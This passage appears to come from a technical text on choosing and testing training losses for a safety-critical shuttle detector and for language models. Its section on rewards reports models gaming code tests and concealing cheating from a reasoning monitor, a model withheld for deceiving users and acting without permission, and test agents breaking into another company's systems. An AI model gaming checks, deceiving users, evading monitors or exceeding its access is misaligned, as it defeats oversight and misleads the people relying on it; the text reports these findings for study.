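Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps a weight q_g for each group. After computing a loss ℓ for an example from group g, it multiplies q_g by e^(ηℓ), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and takes an SGD step with the gradient multiplied by q_g. Suppose adults and wheelchair users start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.1 and 0.9, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60.

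One of their tests used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. An ordinary network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group, because it had learned to rely on the background. The other tests involved classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, and identifying the logical relation between two sentences.

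With standard settings, group DRO often failed. On the celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. The network had fitted every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group, and the largest group loss was no more informative than the average. The effect of severity weights fades for the same reason. Sagawa and colleagues got group DRO to work by preventing a perfect fit, either with early stopping or with a penalty on large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual.

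They also compared it with weights that made every group count equally, after tuning the penalty and stopping time for each method. The table gives the worst group's accuracy in per cent, with the average in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| Celebrities | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
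| Sentences | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

In the first two rows, fixed weights worked well once the network could no longer memorise its data, which partly answers Byrd and Lipton. In the third, weighting the groups equally gave slightly worse results for the worst group, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, which adapts its weights, did better but lowered average accuracy in all three tasks, by 3.5 points on the bird data.

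Group DRO also needs someone to name the groups in advance and label every training example. If nobody creates a group for people pushing prams, the method gives them no protection. It also works poorly when one group is harder than the rest for reasons that training can't change. Suppose the loss for half-hidden pedestrians can't fall below 0.5. Reducing the loss for pedestrians in plain view below 0.5 then doesn't improve the objective, although the network could easily do so. The makers can subtract an estimate of the unavoidable loss from each group's loss, or use group DRO only for groups of similar difficulty.

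### When moving the threshold is better

Every method here makes some other result worse unless the network has spare capacity. A weighted detector that finds more pedestrians will usually also report more empty zones as occupied, and so will an ordinary detector with a lower threshold. A fair comparison therefore sets both detectors to the same rate of needless stops. The figures below are invented.

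| Network | Braking threshold | Misses per 1,000 pedestrians | Needless stops per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.0099 | 8 | 2 |
| Weight of 100 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.004 | 4 | 5 |

The weight has made the detector worse, even though the first two rows make the weighted network look safer. The third row shows that the ordinary network misses fewer pedestrians at the same number of stops. Published results often omit this comparison. Lyssenko and colleagues, for instance, don't report how many more critical pedestrians the original detectors would have found with a lower detection threshold.

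Moving the threshold is the better remedy when the network already gives pedestrians higher probabilities than empty frames and only the threshold is in the wrong place. It requires no retraining, leaves the probabilities unchanged, and can be reversed quickly. For the distance output, the equivalent is to subtract a safety margin from every estimate.

Lowering the threshold can't help if the network ranks a dangerous frame among the obviously empty ones. If the missed pedestrians have probabilities around 0.00001, a threshold low enough to include them would stop the shuttle constantly. The makers should look at those frames before they change the loss. If the frames show crouching children and the recordings contain almost none, then judging by the aircraft results, adding more recordings of crouching children will probably help more than putting a larger weight on the existing few. If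 the recordings contain plenty and the network still misses them, a moderate weight is worth trying, with the threshold adjusted to match.

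## Rewards and language models

Every method so far needs a correct answer for each output, but for some systems no single answer is correct. Suppose the shuttle's makers replaced the hand-written braking software with a second network that decides, ten times a second, how hard to brake. No recording could supply the right pressure for each moment, because many sequences of braking would be both safe and comfortable. But the makers could simulate a whole journey and score it, deducting points for collisions, falls and delay. A language model, which writes text in reply to a prompt, has the same problem because most questions have many acceptable answers. In both cases, training has to rely on a reward for the behaviour as a whole.

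### The policy-gradient identity

Since a simulator usually reports a score without its slope, reinforcement learning relies on the sampling method described earlier, in which the network chooses at random and learns from the result. Let π_θ(a) be the probability that a network with parameters θ picks action a, and let R(a) be the reward. Engineers call π_θ the policy. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) R(a)

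The reward for a given action doesn't depend on θ, so the slope is

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π_θ(a)

This sum covers every possible action, which is far too many for a journey or a paragraph of text. But the slope of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, so π∇log π can replace ∇π:

∇J = Σ π_θ(a) R(a) ∇log π_θ(a) = E[R(a) ∇log π_θ(a)]

The right-hand side is an average over actions that the network picks, so the program can run the network, multiply each reward by the slope of the log-probability of the action, and average the results. The program needs the value of R but not its slope, so the reward can be a count, a simulator's result or a person's rating.

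The drawback is high variance, as in the earlier example of random braking. Suppose a network chooses between two answers with probability 0.5 each, and they earn rewards of 11 and 10. A single trial estimates the slope of the expected reward with respect to the first answer's logit as either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average of these estimates, 0.25, is the correct slope, but their standard deviation is 5.25, which is 21 times as large.

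Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimate less noisy. With a baseline of 10.5, the two estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 and −0.5 × (−0.5), which are both 0.25. The baseline doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to zero. In realistic problems, a baseline removes only part of the noise.

Longer outputs increase the noise. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time), and a single reward multiplies the slope of every term in that sum. If one wrong figure spoils a 1,000-token answer, the update makes the other 999 tokens less likely too. Training can single out the token at fault only by averaging over many answers.

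Rare accidents are a harder problem. If the braking network causes a collision in 1 simulated journey in 10,000, a batch of 500 journeys has only a 5% chance of containing one. Batches without a collision provide no information about collisions, so raising the penalty makes the occasional update bigger but doesn't make such updates more frequent. The makers would do better to start many simulated journeys close to a pedestrian.

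### What next-token prediction aims at

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, has correct answers after all, because the model predicts each token of existing text from the tokens before it. The loss is cross-entropy, added up over the tokens:

L = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This loss is proper, so its expected value is lowest when the model matches the distribution of text. If 30% of the documents that answer some question repeat the same mistake, a model that minimizes this loss will repeat it in 30% of its answers.

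Cleaning the documents would not be enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining on error-free text would still produce models that make false statements. They start from a simpler task, which is to tell valid statements from false ones in an equal mixture of the two. Any language model can do this task by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then prove that

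err ≥ 2 × err_c − V/E − δ

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false and err_c is its error rate as a classifier. V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text.

A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates and no pattern that reveals the right one, so err_c is high for anyone the training text doesn't mention. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like this, the rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% wrong.

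If the δ in the bound is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would reduce the cross-entropy, so training pushes δ towards zero. Błasiok and colleagues used the same kind of argument for calibration. A model that made no errors on such facts would need a large δ, so its loss would be worse than it could be. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a falsehood, but it predicts text badly.

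Low cross-entropy is still a sign of a capable model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, together with other evaluations, as a basis for shared limits on capability. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether what the model writes is true.

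### Preferences and the drift penalty

After pretraining, developers train the model on people's judgements. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual theory gives each answer a hidden reward r and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the sigmoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. Its loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the preferred answer and l the other. They then use policy gradients to maximise

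E[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π_θ ‖ π*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π_θ equals π*.

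Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to avoid both the reward model and the sampling. Solving for r gives β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The preference loss then depends only on the language model:

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

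This loss has an ordinary gradient, but its value is easy to misread because it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. It also falls to 0.63 if training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth, in which case the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Developers should therefore track the probability of the preferred answers as well as the loss.

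Both methods can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and the starting model gives the two equal probability. The rewards then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds by e^4.05, or about 58, and chooses the confident answer over the hedged one 98% of the time.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that in practice a plausible invention earns more reward than an admission of ignorance, because annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO have reduced some false claims, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both can be true if annotators can recognise a famous myth but not an invented date.

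### Why guessing pays

Suppose the shuttle company gives its technicians a language model that answers questions about brake maintenance. A test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero, however small. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test that scores every response 0 or 1 and always scores abstentions 0.

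The remedy is a penalty k for wrong answers. Answering then earns p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only when

p > k/(1 + k)

With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) The shuttle's braking threshold comes from the same calculation.

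| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and would guess the rest correctly one time in five. With no penalty, the model that abstains on the other 30 scores 70, and the one that guesses scores 76. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first still scores 70 but the second scores 4.

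Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. They think developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so adding a few specialised tests for false statements won't change much. They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. The same problem arises in training if the 0-or-1 score is the reward and its average is the baseline. "I don't know" then scores below the baseline whenever any sampled answer is right, so the policy gradient makes it less likely.

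They would like the penalty to reflect real harm but consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because harm depends on the application. The shuttle company knows its application, so if it judges that one wrong answer about brakes does as much harm as nine right ones do good, it should set the penalty at 9 and expect the model to abstain when its confidence is below 90%.

A technician can't tell from a threshold whether the confidence behind an answer is 76% or 99%. The company could have the model state a confidence q and reward it with c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p and also rises with p. The reward therefore favors both accuracy and correctly stated confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed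 a reward of this kind in 2025.

Later work has mostly added to the guessing argument. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses it alongside two other explanations, one of which is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable source of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that false statements are inevitable, since a model can always abstain. The disagreement depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. For the brake assistant, that answer would be unhelpful but not a safety failure.

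*SHS* identifies human feedback as another cause, because raters prefer responses that agree with them. A penalty for wrong answers doesn't remove that pressure if a separate reward model still favours agreement. The proof also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading, since it identifies the best response for a test-taker and doesn't measure any model's behaviour. A penalty can only work if the model's confidence tracks how likely it is to be right. *SHS* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the GPT-4 results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce show that calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

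### When the reward rises and quality falls

A learned reward is an estimate of quality, and training favours answers with high estimates. Some of these answers are good, and others are overrated. Suppose the true quality of answers and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers then has a learned reward about 3.5 above average but a true quality only about 1.8 above average. If a few errors are enormous, a more thorough search selects the answers with those errors, and true quality can fall back towards the average.

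Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings for every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of true quality and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising while the score from the large model rose, levelled off and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the curve

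d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, so going twice as far as the best point loses the whole gain. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. However, the "true" quality was itself the output of a network, so the experiment can't show errors that both kinds of reward model shared.

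The drift penalty did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model. The formula for the best policy helps explain why the penalty offers limited protection. Suppose the starting model uses some trick once in a million answers, and the reward model scores those answers 2 points above all others. The best policy uses the trick in about 2% of answers when β = 0.2 and in 99.8% when β = 0.1. A developer who halves β to get more out of training could therefore make a negligible fault the model's normal behaviour.

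A reward computed by a program can have the same weakness. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that were rewarded for writing code that passed tests. Some models made the tests pass without solving the task. Their written reasoning often described the plan, so the researchers also penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged. Under strong optimisation pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor flagged less of their reasoning.

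Evidence from 2026 is more alarming but less controlled. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it deceived users about what it had done, and went ahead without permission, more often than its predecessor. The published account doesn't identify the reward as the cause of this behaviour. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) claim more generally that current training produces models that cheat for high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano co-invented RLHF and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. His view is informed opinion and doesn't include a rate that could be used in a safety case.

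### Rewards in a safety argument

High reward is weak evidence in a safety case, because training maximises it whether or not it reflects what people want. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) account for this in AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of the AMLAS method. AMLAS-RL keeps the six AMLAS stages, but its data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of fixed data sets, because the system generates its own data by acting. Developers record the reward function, and any separate cost function for violations, in the development log. They choose among candidate models, which may have different rewards, by testing them against the safety requirements. A separate team then uses a verification plan that the developers haven't seen to look for failures.

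Imrie and colleagues use a simulated delivery vehicle as their example. In at least 60% of missions, it must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The reward at each step is a constant times the progress towards the goal, minus 0.1 if the vehicle is in an unsafe zone or 10 if it collides. One collision therefore counts as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. They don't derive this ratio from the hazard analysis.

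| Test | Reached goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model built from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but missed two requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the stage that produced the plans. With 1,000 trials, sampling error in the success rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the passing result of 60.2% is poor evidence that the true rate is at least 60%. The average of 15.9 steps also passed, but it doesn't show how many missions exceeded 20.

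The paper's formulas show why someone should check a reward line by line. As printed, the reward subtracts penalties that are already negative, so a collision would add 10 points. Also, the condition meant to check that the vehicle has arrived uses the code for a collision. The results suggest that the software was right, but a reviewer who saw only the document couldn't be sure of that.

Imrie and colleagues also want verifiers to test for reward hacking, in which a policy scores well through undesirable behaviour. For instance, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load. No single step would look wrong, so the record of failures has to cover sequences of actions.

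Developers of language models have much less established practice to draw on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The proposal followed a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

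The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several guidelines that concern the reward: reviewing training data by hand and with AI agents, avoiding positive reinforcement of reward hacks, and tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. A grader is a program, often another language model, that assigns the reward. OpenAI also says automated graders should not be given the model's step-by-step reasoning.

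If a grader reads a model's reasoning, training favours reasoning that pleases the grader, and people who later monitor it for signs of cheating may find none even when the model cheats, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes this direct pressure, but training still affects the reasoning, because in the policy-gradient identity the reward for the final answer multiplies the slopes of all the tokens that led to it. A developer who relies on monitoring therefore has to test whether the reasoning remains informative.

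Graders can also pass faults from one model to another. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so they can undo its effects. The guidelines would also let any one of several senior managers veto a training run.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI states that it has since introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they rely on a list of risks that could omit the one that matters.

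Outside assessors may be able to test part of the argument. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, will assess the claim "Training did not incentivize subversion" and publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. To test the claim, the assessors will need to find cases where a model evaded a safeguard and check what reward it received.

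## Testing whether the choice was right

Suppose the shuttle's makers choose cross-entropy for the pedestrian probability and the pinball loss for the distance. They still need to check that their program computes these losses correctly and that no other candidate would have produced a safer component. Andrej Karpathy warns in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that training "fails silently", meaning that a program with an error will usually still run, but the network will work a bit worse. The makers should start with tests that take minutes, because a full training run can take days.

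### Before the full training run

An untrained classifier with ten equally likely classes should give each a probability of about 1/10, so its softmax cross-entropy should start near ln 10, or about 2.30. The loss for the shuttle's yes/no output should start at ln 2, or about 0.69, if the output's starting bias is zero. If the makers set the bias to −2.9 to match the 5% of training frames that contain pedestrians, the loss should start at about 0.20.

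The makers can often identify a mistake from a wrong starting loss. With a bias of zero, a starting loss of 0.95 suggests that the program applies the sigmoid twice, because the second sigmoid turns 0.5 into 0.62. If pedestrian frames have a weight of 100, the loss starts at 0.69 when the program divides by the total weight and at 4.12 when it divides by the number of frames. The makers need to know which divisor the program uses, because dividing by the number of frames makes every gradient about six times as large. This check misses some mistakes, such as a softmax applied twice to ten equal logits, which still gives a loss of 2.30.

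Next comes the gradient check. To measure a slope directly, PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) recommends the central difference:

slope ≈ [J(θ + ε) − J(θ − ε)] / (2ε)

For the one-parameter distance model at θ = 10, with ε = 0.001, the average loss is 122.465 at 10.001 and 122.535 at 9.999. Dividing the difference, −0.07, by 0.002 gives −35, the slope calculated by hand earlier. This method evaluates the loss twice for every number checked, so PyTorch has a fast mode that shifts all the inputs together in a random direction and compares a single number. The makers can also save time by checking only their own loss formula on a few dozen logits.

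The numerical gradient check should use 64-bit numbers, because PyTorch's default shift of 10⁻⁶ is designed for that precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, values near 122.5 are about 0.0000076 apart, while the default shift changes the loss by only 0.00007 in total, so rounding alone could make the estimated slope wrong by about 10%. A reply in the forum thread *Gradients are different on single and double precision* warns that the error can easily reach 100%.

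A loss can pass the gradient check and still be impossible to train on. The count of missed pedestrians passes because the computed and estimated slopes are both zero. Karpathy mentions programmers who mean to clip the gradients but clip the loss instead, which makes training ignore outliers. If the program limits the loss to 3, a pedestrian given a probability of 0.01 has no effect on training, because the unclipped loss would be 4.6. The clipped loss also passes the check, so the makers should include some badly wrong predictions and confirm that their slopes are not zero. A loss with a deliberately altered gradient, such as the straight-through estimate, should fail the check.

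The makers then train the network on a handful of frames until it memorises them. The frames might show an empty road, an adult in plain view, a crouching child and a person half hidden by a hedge. Cross-entropy and the pinball loss should both approach zero. The Gaussian log loss has no lower limit, because it keeps falling as the predicted spread shrinks, so anyone using it should compare the predictions with the labels instead.

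If the loss stalls, the value where it stalls can help identify the mistake. With one pedestrian frame and one empty frame, applying the sigmoid twice makes the loss stall at 0.50, because the outputs can only range from 0.5 to 0.73 instead of from 0 to 1. Another common mistake is to store the predictions as a column and the labels as a row, which makes many libraries compare every prediction with every label. For two adults at 17 and 34 metres, both predictions then settle at 25.5 metres, and the average squared error stalls at 72.25.

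ESIEE's *Diagnostics*, a course page from a French engineering school, stresses that memorising a tiny batch shows only that the model, loss, optimiser and data pipeline can work together, not that the model performs well on new data.

Karpathy also trains a copy of the network with every input set to zero. For the shuttle, this copy can learn only that pedestrians appear in 5% of frames, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.199. A network trained on the actual images that reached 0.19 would have learned almost nothing from them, even though its loss might look good.

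### While the network trains

During the full run, the makers should plot the loss and their chosen metrics for both training and validation frames. Karpathy advises calculating the evaluation curves over the whole data set rather than smoothing results from single batches. If the training objective includes severity weights or penalties, the makers should also calculate the training loss without them to compare with the validation loss. Otherwise, the validation loss may be lower only because it leaves them out, and the makers may waste time looking for leaked data.

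Validation loss and accuracy can rise together. The table below shows invented results for 100 pedestrian frames at two stages of training.

| Stage | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Accuracy at 0.5 | Missed at 0.0099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.7 for 90 frames, 0.3 for 10 | 0.44 | 90% | 0 |
| Late | 0.99 for 93 frames, 0.001 for 7 | 0.49 | 93% | 7 |

Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each output falls, so it improves when three more frames cross to the correct side. Cross-entropy also depends on how wrong the remaining errors are, and the seven confident mistakes account for nearly all of the loss late in training. This happens when a network has fitted its training frames and its logits keep growing.

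The late version is more accurate, but with it the shuttle would drive on in seven cases where the early version would have braked. Recalibration might solve this problem. Halving the logits would raise those seven probabilities from 0.001 to 0.031, above the braking threshold.

The average loss also does not show which frames the network is learning from. The makers can measure this by adding up the absolute slopes of the loss at the logit for each hazard group, then dividing each group's sum by the total for all groups. Suppose that, partway through training, the groups below have the average outputs shown.

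| Group | Frames | Output | Share with cross-entropy | Share with a weight of 100 on pedestrians | Share with focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 9,500 | 0.01 | 67% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Adults in plain view | 450 | 0.95 | 16% | 46% | 1% |
| Half-hidden pedestrians | 40 | 0.6 | 11% | 33% | 37% |
| Crouching children | 10 | 0.1 | 6% | 19% | 62% |

The weight triples the children's share, but almost half of the total now comes from adults whom the network already detects. With focal loss, just ten frames provide most of the gradient.

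No particular share is correct. The shares also don't show direction, so two groups with large shares may push the parameters in opposite directions and cancel each other out. The measure is most useful for explaining why a group isn't improving. If the children have a large share and the network still misses them, giving them a larger weight is unlikely to help.

### Errors by severity and expected cost

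After training, the makers should measure errors separately for each situation that matters in the hazard analysis, because an average test score can hide poor results in rare situations. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing the operating environment into scenarios and measuring error rates and calibration in each one. For the shuttle, one scenario might be a child stepping out 11 metres ahead while the shuttle is travelling at full speed.

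Some errors can safely count for less than others. Cheng and colleagues calculate that, with their example camera, one pixel covers less than a centimetre at 50 metres. They would also ignore wrong pixels along an object's border if the planning software keeps a large enough distance from every object. However, a test for dense clusters of errors can give different results at different scales. In their example, no 2-by-2 square has more than one wrong pixel out of four, but a 3-by-3 square has four out of nine.

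The makers can then combine the errors into an expected cost. Suppose they test two models on 100,000 frames from a quiet route, of which 1,000 show a pedestrian in the braking zone. They treat each frame as a separate braking decision and count a miss as equal to 100 needless stops. Model A misses 5% of pedestrians and stops needlessly in 0.1% of empty frames. Model B misses 0.5% and stops needlessly in 2%.

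| | Model A | Model B | A component that never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 50 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Needless stops | 99 | 1,980 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.85% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Total cost | 5,099 | 2,480 | 100,000 |

Model B's weighted loss is less than half of Model A's, although B is less accurate than a component that never brakes. B has the lower loss whenever a miss is more than about 42 times as bad as a needless stop, so the ranking doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

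Model B missed five of 1,000 pedestrians, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which puts its total cost between roughly 2,140 and 3,140. Model A's interval is about 3.7% to 6.5%, so even its lowest plausible cost, about 3,800, is higher. The ranking is therefore fairly safe, but the test does not show that B misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the makers would need to test it on about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss.

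These intervals assume the cases are independent. If the 1,000 frames came from 40 people, with 25 frames of each, the real uncertainty would be much larger. The makers should count encounters instead of frames, or calculate the interval by resampling whole encounters.

### Calibration near the threshold

The braking rule needs accurate probabilities around 0.01. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe the usual test, which groups similar predictions and compares them with the observed proportions in labelled data that the model hasn't trained on. A standard statistic for one group is

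z = Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ) / √(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

where yᵢ is 1 if a pedestrian is there and qᵢ is the model's output. If the outputs are calibrated and the cases independent, z should usually lie between −2 and 2.

Suppose the model outputs about 0.009 for each of 20,000 held-out frames. About 180 of these frames should contain pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 13. If the makers find 260, z is 6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The observed frequency is then 0.013, so the shuttle drives on in these frames when it should brake. With only 200 frames, the expected number would be 1.8, and the test could detect only a huge error.

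A single score for the whole model can hide this. Expected calibration error averages the gaps between predicted and observed probabilities, weighted by the number of frames. If the gap is 0.0001 in 98% of frames and 0.02 in the 2% near the threshold, the score is only 0.0005.

Another test helps identify why a model is miscalibrated. The makers fit two numbers, a and b, on held-out frames so that σ(a + bz) matches the outcomes, where z is now the model's logit. A calibrated model gives a = 0 and b = 1. If the makers trained with a weight of 100 on pedestrians and did not correct for it, a should be about −4.6 and b about 1. If the model is overconfident, b is below 1. For an ideal model trained with focal loss at γ = 2, b is between 2.5 and 3.

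A shift in *a* can also come from the data. If pedestrians appear in 5% of training frames but only 1% of frames on a new route, and they look the same in both, *a* should be about −1.65 even with a suitable loss. The National Academies say that calibration needs comparatively little data if the data closely reflect conditions in service. The claim that little data is needed is optimistic for the shuttle, because so few frames near its threshold contain a pedestrian.

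### Comparing candidate losses

Model A might do as well as Model B with a lower threshold, so Model B's lower cost doesn't prove that it had the better loss. Before comparing two candidates, the makers should choose each one's threshold on validation frames to give the lowest expected cost. They can't compare the loss values themselves, because two losses can give different values for the same prediction. For a pedestrian with an output of 0.6, cross-entropy is 0.51 and focal loss is 0.08.

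ESIEE defines a controlled experiment as one that changes a single planned factor and keeps the other conditions as stable as reasonably possible. A controlled comparison of two losses therefore uses the same data, architecture and number of training steps for both. The learning rate has to be set separately for each loss, because losses differ in curvature.

Each loss should get the same amount of tuning. The makers could try the same five learning rates for each, such as ESIEE's suggested values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and extend the range if the best value is at either end. If one loss has an extra setting, such as γ or a severity weight, they should give the other loss the same total number of trials. Otherwise the loss with the extra setting may score better only because it had more trials.

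They also need to repeat each run with several random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the frames. Suppose five runs with cross-entropy have costs of 2,610, 2,480, 2,890, 2,550 and 2,720, an average of 2,650. Five runs with a weighted loss have costs of 2,430, 2,700, 2,510, 2,820 and 2,390, an average of 2,570. The weighted loss's average is 80 lower, but the standard error of that difference is about 109, so the seeds alone could easily explain it. To reduce the standard error to 40, the makers would need about 37 runs of each loss. They might reasonably decide that such a small gain isn't worth the computation and keep the simpler loss.

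Choosing the best run by its test result introduces another bias. Suppose ten models all have a true miss rate of 0.5%, and the makers test each on a different set of 1,000 pedestrians. The chance that at least one model misses two or fewer is nearly three in four, and that model's measured miss rate would be less than half its true rate. The makers should use validation frames for every choice, including the learning rate, threshold and seed, and test only the final model on fresh frames. The National Academies also recommend that a separate team specify and collect the test data.

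### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models that pass all these tests equally well can still differ in unfamiliar conditions, as the models in *Predicting is not Understanding* did. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of networks that differed only in their random seeds. Image classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks for grading diabetic eye disease also had similar accuracy on familiar images but varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. They call this underspecification, because the data, loss and architecture don't determine which of these models training will produce.

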